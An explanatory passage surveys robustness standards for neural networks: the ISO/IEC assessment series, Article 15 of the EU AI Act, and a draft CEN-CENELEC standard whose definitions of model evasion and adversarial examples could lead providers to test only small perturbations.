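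The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a series on the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) gives an overview of testing methods, including field trials and mathematical proofs. The second part (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which use proofs instead of trial attacks. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3*, which ISO/IEC is still drafting, explains how to choose and apply statistical methods. These documents mainly cover assessment methods, and an evaluator still has to decide which attacks a particular detector should withstand.

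*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resilient to outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Providers must also, "where appropriate", take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. An ordinary spam filter is unlikely to count as high-risk.

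Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify perturbation levels or mention tests above an expected budget. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to include a robustness curve. It does allow providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, which could include a separate control that catches extreme inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and argues for closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

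More detailed European standards are being developed. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC circulated *Artificial intelligence*, a draft cybersecurity standard that supports Article 15, for comment. It has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. It states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and aims for measures in proportion to the risk.

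The draft defines model evasion as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. It defines an adversarial example more narrowly, as an input with a "small perturbation". A provider who relies on the narrower definition might test only small perturbations and overlook attacks that the draft counts as evasion.
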